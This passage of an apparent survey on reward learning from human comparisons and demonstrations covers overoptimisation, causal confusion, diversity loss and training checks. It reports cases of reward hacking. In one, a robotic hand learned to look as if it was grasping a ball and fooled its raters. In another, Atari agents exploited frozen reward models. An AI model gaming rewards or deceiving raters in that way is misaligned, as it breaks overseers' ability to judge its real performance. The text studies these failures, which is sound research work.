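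The most direct update with current models is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that each proxy could support. If $K$ is the KL divergence that training may spend, the gain grows roughly as

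$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The policy could safely move further until $K$ reaches $\log M$. Beyond that point, extra optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, roughly doubles $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, which supports about twice the KL budget and about 40% more gain.

For the smallest proxy, with error-free labels and best-of-$n$ selection, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two. It clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$, which explained 57.1%, or $\sqrt{M}$, which explained 80.3%. The pattern also held when simulated human noise changed a third of the labels.

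Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 pairs for each. Their curve therefore shows the value of covering more prompts, and more pairs for the same prompts might help less. They also selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy instead of training a new policy. Reinforcement learning can reach responses that the reference policy would almost never produce, so it could run into worse errors.

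Overoptimisation does not occur in every training run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, using a language model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward. All 25,600 answers sampled in a run were also checked against an answer key that the judging model never saw. Throughout the 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the judge slightly underrated the policy's answers on average and never came to overrate them. However, the run was short, and whether an answer is correct is a narrower question than whether people like it.

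### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

A reward model can be especially misleading when a feature of the data correlates with good behaviour but isn't what people want. Suppose a robot feeds a patient, and let $z$ be the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The true reward is $-|z|$, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth. If the spoon stays in front of the mouth in every recorded attempt, the reward $-z$ fits the comparisons equally well. But $-z$ keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth. When the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is $-20$ and the learned reward is $+20$.

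*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports this error in a simulated feeding robot. Few of the recorded attempts went behind the patient's head, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even past it. The paper calls such errors causal confusion, because the reward model rewards a feature that accompanies the preferred behavior but doesn't cause the preference.

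They studied three tasks, with 52,326 comparisons for each. They generated the comparisons from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and labeled them using the true reward. For each task, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
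|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm learned to spin very fast because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data. Spinning received an average learned reward of 45, while the policy that reached the target received 3, so the fault was in the learned reward and not in the reinforcement learning. The unseen comparisons could not reveal this problem because they came from the same source as the training data.

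Test accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy quality when Tien and colleagues added simulated human errors to the labels. Policies got much worse while test accuracy stayed high, and some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Leaving irrelevant features such as joint speeds out of the reward model's input greatly helped the reaching arm. It did not help the feeding robot, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. The feeding data therefore has to include attempts in which the spoon goes too far.

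For language models, the best-known feature of this kind is length. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When an improvement made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. In the 2024 study of DPO-type methods, smaller policies relied more on length than larger ones, and correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies.

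A policy can learn the same confusion even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents in the video game CoinRun, when trained with the coin always on the right, could learn to run right instead of going for the coin.

### Performance on new inputs

Policies trained on preferences have often done better on unfamiliar inputs than policies trained on demonstrations. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles, the policy trained with human feedback clearly beat the one trained only on Reddit demonstrations, and it came close to a model of the same size trained on news summaries. But the demonstrations were not very good: people gave the top mark to 23% of the summaries written by Reddit users, compared with 45% of those from the feedback policy. The researchers did not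 collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations because of the cost, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the type of feedback and how much from its quality.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied the question more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using 7-billion-parameter models. They trained models on Reddit posts and tested them on news. They also tested instruction-following models on kinds of instruction that differed from their training data, including some with several steps. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gave better answers than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and new inputs, and its advantage was largest when the new inputs differed most from the training data.

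Similar findings on synthetic tasks led to the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which contrasts supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). Later studies reported the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Those experiments used rewards that a program can check, not human preferences. More recent studies attribute much of the difference to the data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that SFT generalised as well as RL, or better, when it had suitable examples. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that the experiments behind the slogan varied considerably. One used training examples without long written-out reasoning, and many measured whether a model kept its old abilities, not whether it gained new ones.

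Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of coverage in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, such as science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but it used far less data, because reinforcement learning generated eight attempts per problem.

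Hou and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, and its general score came close to that of reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total as well, removed the remaining difference. The incorrect attempts may have helped because many contain correct intermediate steps. Fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. The larger datasets covered more of the rare solution methods, and the fine-tuned models used those methods more often on the new tasks.

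Demonstrations can therefore generalise well if they cover enough different ways of doing a task. But most of the demonstrations in the best mixture came from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, so using them does not avoid that stage. Nobody has yet run an equally careful experiment with human preferences. The advantage that Kirk and colleagues found may also be partly due to preference data containing more kinds of response, including bad ones.

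### Loss of diversity

In experiments by Kirk and colleagues, RLHF policies gave much less varied responses to the same input than fine-tuned policies did. On some measures, their responses to different inputs were also more alike. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 500 inputs and measured how much the responses varied in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted each other.

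Later work shows that demonstrations can narrow a policy even more. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. The "Think" version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models. The "Instruct" version started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained further on examples from a wider range of sources. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

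| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or DPO, kept 93% of the variety. Their rewards came mostly from checking answers automatically, so this result is weak evidence about human preferences. Comparing Think with Instruct is more informative. Both went through the same three kinds of training, but Think lost most of its variety while imitating two teachers. Training on the wider Instruct data restored some of the variety Think had lost, and DPO then removed more.

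Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the decline in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but 38% remained on a set of programming problems. In creative writing, the trained models' stories were much more alike than the original model's, yet a language model used as a judge preferred them over 97% of the time.

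Loss of diversity also affects later data collection. If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, most pairs of its answers give people nothing to choose between, as in the example with three responses. On grade-school mathematics, 16 answers from the trained models contained only about 1.3 distinct answers on average, by a measure that counts similar answers as one.

### Listing what the dataset contains

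Developers can start checking for narrow coverage before training by listing the prompts and behaviours in the comparisons. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) gives such a list for 16,038 human comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena. They include 2,564 mathematics prompts and cover more than 121 languages. English has 8,842 pairs, Chinese 1,823 and German 568. After the six largest languages, about 2,400 pairs remain for more than 115 others, an average of roughly 20 each. A developer who relied on this dataset alone would know almost nothing about how well a reward model worked in most of these languages.

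Behaviours are harder to count than prompts. Hou and colleagues asked a language model to label the methods used in each mathematical solution, merged the labels into 138 methods, and treated a method as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times. A language model could also label refusals, apologies, invented citations and unusual lengths in preference data. It helps to count each feature separately in the preferred and rejected responses, because if apologies appear mostly in preferred responses, the reward model may learn to reward apologising. For a robot, a plot of the positions it reached can show gaps in coverage, and would have shown that the spoon rarely went behind the head.

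Published audits show other things to look for. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compare preference datasets by size, label errors and how much information the pairs contain. *Value Imprint* (2024) assigns a human value to each preference, using people to label part of the data and a trained classifier to label the rest. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) examines the widely used Helpful and Harmless dataset and describes itself as the first external audit of a preference dataset. Preference datasets used for safety training contain harmful responses on purpose, so counting harmful text does not measure defects. For this reason, the paper cautions that findings from audits of ordinary training text do not necessarily extend to preference datasets.

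A list or an audit can only reveal gaps in categories that somebody thought to include. It also describes only the data, and a policy later trained on that data may learn to do something nobody listed.

### Checks during training

**Accuracy on fresh samples.** The developer periodically draws new pairs of responses from the current policy, asks people which they prefer, and counts how often the reward model agrees. The samples must be fresh because a measure's accuracy can fall as the policy changes. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with people on about 57% of pairs from the fine-tuned models but only about 50% of pairs from the policies trained with feedback, no better than chance. Their reward model agreed with people on 62% of the latter pairs.

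About 400 comparisons are enough to measure a reward model's accuracy to within five percentage points. That accuracy has to be compared with how often people agree with each other. On news summaries, the largest policy-sized reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested agreed with people 66.5% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so an accuracy of 66% there would not be alarming.

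This check misses faults that both responses share, so some of the pairs should compare responses from the current policy with responses from the reference policy or an earlier version. If people start to prefer the earlier version while the score is still rising, the policy is overoptimised. Average accuracy can also be high even when a few responses are badly overrated, so part of the sample should come from the highest-scoring responses.

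**Disagreement among reward models.** Several reward models trained with different random starting points or on different subsets of the comparisons should agree on responses similar to their training data and may disagree on others. Measuring the spread of their scores needs no human labels, so a developer can do it throughout training. A growing spread suggests that the policy is producing responses the comparisons don't cover. But agreement is only weak evidence of safety, because the models can all make the same mistake. For example, every model trained on the feeding data might learn $-z$ instead of $-|z|$, and all of them would then give a high score to a spoon behind the head.

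**KL divergence** measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy but not whether the move was harmful. In the example, raising the share of invented citations from 0.1% to 29% produces a KL divergence of only 1.4, while a harmless change of style that adds 0.01 per token produces 5 over a 500-token response. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for a similar amount of optimisation, so a safe limit for one method does not carry over to another.

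Penalising the divergence may not solve the problem either. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. Tien and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the states in the training data, and their policies got worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well.

**Relabelling.** People can also relabel a random sample of old comparisons. If the new labels often differ from the old ones, the labels are noisy or the standards have changed. Stiennon and colleagues tracked agreement throughout their project. Their contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the contractors were applying much the same standard as the researchers.

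Relabelling misses errors that people make consistently. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A second person watching the same video would probably be fooled too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers cases where the raters' condition systematically shifts their judgements. The reward model can learn the shift, and training then magnifies it exponentially, as in the citation example. If the second group of raters is in the same condition as the first, the two sets of labels will agree.

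The human checks are all poor at finding rare faults. If people read 300 random responses and find no invented citation, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that answers a million questions a day would produce 10,000 responses with invented citations.

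## Starting from demonstrations and improving with comparisons

A policy learns little from comparisons when all its attempts fail in the same way. If a robot succeeds at a task 1% of the time, only about 2% of random pairs of attempts contain one success and one failure. At a success rate of 40%, 48% of pairs do. Imitating demonstrations can bring a policy to that level before anyone compares its attempts. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) first trained robot policies on five manipulation tasks to a success rate of about 40%, then recorded 500 attempts per task to use for comparisons.

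The procedure starts with the same stages as the standard recipe for language models: imitating demonstrations, comparing the policy's own attempts, training a reward model and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes the policy to new states, so people compare clips of the new behaviour. The reward model trains on the old and new comparisons together, the policy trains again, and the cycle repeats until training ends. The demonstrations determine which behaviour people compare first, and later comparisons cover new behaviour as the policy changes.

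### Nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this procedure on nine games. They chose three of them, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because an agent that explores at random rarely scores in them. An expert game tester recorded between 12 and 84 minutes of play for each game. The agent then trained for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds, without seeing the game score.

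Each comparison showed two clips of about 1.7 seconds. The judge could prefer one, call them equal or reject the pair as impossible to compare. The largest budget was 6,800 labels, with 500 collected before reinforcement learning began and the rest at a falling rate during training. Smaller budgets had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. In most runs, a program supplied the labels by checking which clip earned more points. In others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning judged the clips.

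The table shows average scores with 6,800 labels from the program. The last column includes extra labels that the researchers generated from the demonstrations.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
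| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

Agents trained only on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Points are so rare in these games that in most pairs neither clip earns any, and the judge calls them equal. Demonstrations bring the agent to situations where clips differ. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode of play, improved results significantly, and half did about as well as the full set.

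Comparisons also improved on imitation. The researchers report that about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, though their detailed results show only six games in which every number of labels tested was enough. However, imitation was a weak baseline. Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons outscored the demonstrator's average in Pong, Enduro and Breakout but fell far short of it in the other six games.

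Part of the shortfall arises because a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 10 points gets the same losing label whether the other clip is worth 11 points or 100. In Seaquest, the reward model did not capture how much more the agent could earn by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting enemies, and the agent never learned to surface.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. At the study's rate of 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours, while the longest set of demonstrations took less than an hour and a half. These figures exclude the time the expert spent learning to play.

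### Automatic labels and poor demonstrators

Demonstrations can also produce comparisons without extra human labeling. The first 500 pairs contained 1,000 clips of the newly cloned policy. Ibarz and colleagues matched each clip with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as better, producing 1,000 more labels. These labels raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They were essential in Private Eye, where ordinary comparisons without them left the agent much worse than pure imitation.

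The automatic labels are only as good as the demonstrator. In Breakout, a good way to score is to tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The demonstrator never did this, and labels that favoured the demonstrator's play lowered the agent's score.

In the driving game Enduro, the demonstrator played so poorly that the trained agents did better in every condition. Training rewarded imitation throughout, so the demonstrations held the agent back. Gradually removing the imitation term raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed it. A developer can tell which case applies by having people compare clips of the policy with clips of the demonstrator. Once people regularly prefer the policy's clips, imitation should be given less weight.

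Demonstrations also have to match what the agent will see. The researchers hid the score from the agent by blacking out part of the screen. When they accidentally did this slightly differently in the demonstrations, the agent's scores dropped to zero in the games where it relied most on demonstrations.

### Human judges and frozen reward models

The contractors' labels worked about as well as the program's in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge.

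Another problem was that people rewarded behaviour they thought would lead to points, although the instructions told them to judge only the outcome on the screen. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which don't lower the score, and the agent became passive. Each game had only one run with human labels, so these examples illustrate the problem more than they measure it.

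Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent. They froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train an agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found behaviour to which the reward model assigned too much reward. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed.

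Those reward models had learned from 6,800 labels collected over an entire training run. The labels were still too narrow, presumably because they covered the states one agent had visited and the new agent reached others. When labelling continues during training, an exploit appears in the clips as soon as it becomes common, and people can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops of this kind during ordinary training, but reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

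### Demonstrations as a first guess about the reward

The Atari reward model needed thousands of labels because it had to learn from raw pixels, but a person teaching a robot at home might give only 15. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) introduces DemPref, a method designed to learn from that few. It assumes that the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$ of a few known features, such as the distances from the goal and from an obstacle, so it only has to learn the weights $w$.

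DemPref starts by treating all weights up to a fixed size as equally likely. It then updates this belief by Bayes' rule, first with the demonstrations $\xi_i^D$ and then with each answer to a comparison:

$$P(w \mid \text{data}) \propto \exp\Big(\lambda_D \sum_i w \cdot \Phi(\xi^D_i)\Big) \prod_j P(\text{answer}_j \mid w).$$

The number $\lambda_D$ measures how reliable the demonstrator is, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each answer. The first factor simplifies the rational-choice model by leaving out a normalising term that also depends on $w$.

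Suppose a robot arm's trajectories have two features, progress towards the goal and clearance from an obstacle, and only three sets of weights are possible. The person gives one demonstration with features (2, 1), and $\lambda_D$ is 1. The person then compares two trajectories and prefers the one with 2 more units of clearance and 1 less unit of progress.

| Weights (progress, clearance) | At first | After the demonstration | After the comparison |
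|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 33% | 40% | 20% |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 33% | 45% | 55% |
| (0, 1) | 33% | 15% | 24% |

The demonstration makes it unlikely that the person cares only about clearance, but they might still care only about progress. The comparison then makes that unlikely too.

In simulations, DemPref needed 10 comparisons after one demonstration to reach an accuracy that took 30 comparisons without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a reaching task. Three demonstrations were better than one in the landing task, but in the driving task they were better only early on. They were worse in the reaching task, where good demonstrations were harder to produce and several poor ones led the method to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

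Palan and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the demonstration as a third option in each question. If the person ranked a new trajectory first, it replaced the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor.

### Why demonstrations should come first

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) extended DemPref and proved that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. The total information about $w$ is what the demonstrations give, plus what the answers add once the demonstrations are known. The demonstrations give the same information whether they come first or last, because the robot does not influence them. The answers can add more if the robot has already seen the demonstrations when it chooses its questions, because it can avoid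 asking about what they have already shown.

This argument is exact for a single question, but for a series it holds only if the robot chooses the best series as a whole. DemPref picks one question at a time, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy approach has no general guarantee. The argument also wouldn't apply if the robot could request demonstrations of particular situations, because their value would then depend on what it had already learned. Still, the simulated learner of Jeon and colleagues, which could request either kind of feedback at any time, tended to request demonstrations first and comparisons later.

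Bıyık and colleagues also have the robot stop asking questions when no available question is expected to provide enough information to justify the burden of answering it, such as the time it takes.

Palan and colleagues tested the original DemPref with 15 people and a real robot arm. The arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each participant trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these amounts because they gave similar accuracy in simulation.

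Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both), but they did not find it significantly easier to use. Many struggled to steer the arm, but each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting.

Many of the robots trained only on demonstrations never tried to reach the goal. They had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the robot in one of the test layouts than in training. Robots trained with DemPref had this problem much less. Palan and colleagues expected that more varied training layouts and better features would have helped the robots trained only on demonstrations, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

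### What theory says about the combination

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a method similar to the one used for language models. A policy cloned from demonstrations produces the trajectories that people compare, and a KL penalty then keeps the trained policy near the clone.

A short argument shows why staying near the clone is safe. Let $V$ be a policy's average true reward and $V^*$ the best possible. Suppose that the expert is within $\varepsilon_E$ of the best, and let $\kappa$ be the KL divergence between the expert and the clone. With a penalty of $\beta$ per unit of divergence, the expert's penalised score is at least $V^* - \varepsilon_E - \beta\kappa$. If training comes within $\varepsilon_T$ of the best penalised score, its result can be at most $\varepsilon_T$ worse than the expert on that measure. The penalty is never negative, so the true reward is at least as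 high as the penalised score, and

$$V^* - V(\pi) \le \varepsilon_E + \varepsilon_T + \beta\kappa.$$

$\kappa$ shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. A developer with twice as many demonstrations can therefore double $\beta$ without loosening the bound. The stronger penalty narrows the search, and the number of practice runs in the guarantee falls by half.

The guarantee has the same form when the reward comes from comparisons, given enough of both demonstrations and comparisons. But if the expert is optimal, or always acts the same way in the same state, the required number of demonstrations is already enough to make the clone about as good as the final target, so comparisons add nothing. In this theory, comparisons help when the expert is both inconsistent and imperfect, as people usually are. Cloning alone then guarantees only an error of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$,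 while the full method guarantees $\varepsilon$, for example 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the comparisons continue during training. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, first clones the expert. It then draws a boundary around the clone that contains the expert's policy with high probability, and only tries policies inside it. The boundary's radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. Over $T$ rounds of comparison, the total reward lost by trying inferior policies is at most of the order of

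$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log(1 + T/n)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action in the expert's behaviour. It counts both the chance that the expert is in that state at a given step and the chance that it then takes that action. With 1,000 rounds, increasing the demonstrations from 100 to 10,000 cuts the first term by a factor of five and the second by a factor of ten.

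In two small discrete worlds and two simulated robot tasks, BRIDGE lost less reward than either cloning alone or comparisons from scratch. Its results depended on the size of the boundary, because one that was too wide saved little searching and one that was too tight could exclude the best policy. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy. In a game like Enduro, where the best policy is far from the demonstrations, the same boundary could exclude the better policies that comparisons are meant to find.

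*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) tested preference training on OpenVLA, a large robot model that maps images and instructions to actions. The cloned starting policy succeeded in 40.5% of attempts on average. Further cloning on a mixture of demonstrations and the robot's own attempts did not improve on this, even with extra weight on the moments when a person had intervened. Preference training raised the rate to 48%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that a robot's own attempts can be more useful for preference training than as examples to copy.

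### When separate stages waste information

In the usual language-model recipe, demonstrations train the starting policy and comparisons train the reward model. Neither dataset corrects errors in the other. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, show what this means when there are only a few possible responses. The cloned policy gives each response its share of the demonstrations, as if it had learned a reward $R_D$. Training against a reward $R_P$ learned from comparisons then gives

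$$\pi(y) \propto e^{(R_D(y) + R_P(y))/\beta}.$$

The two rewards are added regardless of how much data supports each. Suppose that two responses are equally good and each appears in 50 of 100 demonstrations, but by chance the first wins six of ten comparisons. The staged recipe gives the first response a probability of 60%, and would do so even with a million evenly split demonstrations. Pooling the data gives 56/110, or 51%. The staged recipe makes the same error when there are ten lopsided demonstrations and 100 evenly split comparisons. A developer can raise $\beta$ to trust the reward model less, but that weakens all its scores, including those based on plenty of data.

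Li and colleagues also give an example with 50 possible actions whose rewards are almost equal, so each should have a probability of about 2%. The 2,000 demonstrations contain only actions 1 to 45, while the comparisons cover every pair of actions 200 times. Cloning gives the last five actions a probability of zero. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies that probability by a factor from the reward model, so it stays zero, even though thousands of comparisons show that these actions are about as good as the rest. Joint training gives each missing action a probability of about 1.97%, according to the paper's formula.

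The example favors joint training because it has 245,000 comparisons and only 2,000 demonstrations. With five comparisons per pair, the formula gives each missing action a probability of about 1.3%, because joint training still treats absence from the demonstrations as evidence against an action. Real language models also never assign a probability of exactly zero. Joint training can't fill a gap that both datasets share, and in practice they would usually share this one, because the comparisons tend to come from the cloned policy, which would rarely produce the missing actions.

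### Joint training and its cost

Li and colleagues' method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), alternates between two steps. The policy first trains against the current reward model. The reward model then learns from both datasets, raising the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones and of demonstrations relative to the policy's latest outputs. The second comparison resembles the automatic labels in the Atari study, but its effect fades as the policy comes to match the demonstrations.

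The researchers tested AIHF on a language model with a billion parameters, using 10,000 demonstrations and a separate reward model to score the outputs. With 5,000 comparisons, AIHF scored 1.17 and the staged recipe scored 0.71. With 10,000 comparisons, they scored 1.19 and 0.90. AIHF's advantage shrank with more comparisons, as one would expect if the demonstrations were making up for a lack of comparisons.

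In three simulated robot tasks, the demonstrations were high quality, but the comparisons included only poor and middling behaviour. The staged recipe failed to improve on its cloned starting policy because its reward model had not been trained on expert behaviour. AIHF did much better, even though it started from a random policy.

These experiments suggest that training in separate stages is most wasteful when one dataset is much smaller than the other, or one covers good behaviour that the other lacks. If both are large and cover the same behaviour, there is less to gain from combining the stages.

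Joint training takes more computation because each update of the reward model needs new outputs from a newly retrained policy. Li and colleagues could not run the standard version, which uses the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, for a 7-billion-parameter model on their eight graphics processors. They replaced the policy step with rounds of DPO on the policy's own best and worst outputs. This version averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for ordinary DPO. A variant that only adds an imitation term to the DPO loss needs much less computation and averaged 64.3%.

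The developer must also choose how much weight to give the demonstrations in the reward model. In the staged recipe, a poor demonstrator harms only the starting policy and the comparisons drawn from it, but in joint training the demonstrator's habits affect the reward directly, as they did through the automatic labels in Breakout.

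## Dividing an annotation budget between demonstrations and comparisons

In the Atari experiments, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and comparisons when training language models. They did more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, counting each demonstration or comparison as one. Each run devoted 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its budget to demonstrations. The models trained on the demonstrations first and then on the comparisons, usually with DPO. The main models had 7 and 8 billion parameters.

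With fewer than about 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to spend a larger share on comparisons, and a good split sometimes did as well as a poor split with two to five times as much data. For example, on summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. In mathematics, though, even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

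### The cold-start problem

Comparisons helped much less without any demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues trained base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training, directly on comparisons. Small models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually improved at summarisation and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. When they first spent less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations, results rose by 15 to 20% on tests such as GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems.

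The base model often answered these problems without any reasoning, even when told to use numbered steps. Its whole answer to one problem was that a pair of boots cost 200 dollars, when the correct price was 104. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that DPO penalises the large change in style from bare answers to worked solutions.

The source of the comparisons may be a second cause. The researchers generated the mathematics pairs with a model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so both responses in a pair would usually have shown steps. DPO only raises the score of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so a pair in which both show steps gives no direct information about answers without them.

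Suppose a base model gives a bare answer 98% of the time, and these answers are always wrong. The other 2% of its responses are worked solutions, half of them correct and half faulty. Comparisons between worked solutions then teach it to produce correct ones 19 times as often as faulty ones. If the share of bare answers stays the same, the model still fails about 98% of the time. The same comparisons would help far more if demonstrations had already taught the model to show its steps.

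| Model | Bare answer | Correct steps | Faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Base model after comparisons | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| After demonstrations | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| After demonstrations, then comparisons | 2% | 93.1% | 4.9% |

On this reading, the cold start is a coverage problem. The final policy gives correct steps 93 times as often as the base model does, but only 1.9 times as often as the model trained on demonstrations. The comparisons cover good solutions but not the base model's most common mistake.

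Training on 10,000 comparisons alone changed the base model's behaviour a good deal, but not into the behaviour that the data showed. Its answers to 50 test problems averaged 568 characters, compared with 289 before training and 457 in the training data, and many of them rambled. On one problem, about boots, the trained model repeated the same wrong line several times. With 1,000 demonstrations followed by 9,000 comparisons, answers averaged 446 characters and usually followed the required format. Demonstrations also improved instruction following, where the base model's style was presumably closer to the target, but the gains were smaller and more gradual.

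Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the style penalty, improved mathematics performance only slightly, so the penalty doesn't seem to fully explain the problem. Nor is the problem specific to DPO, since it also appeared with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from responses marked as good or bad instead of from pairs. But the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, was ten times lower for DPO than for demonstrations, and this may explain some of the difference.

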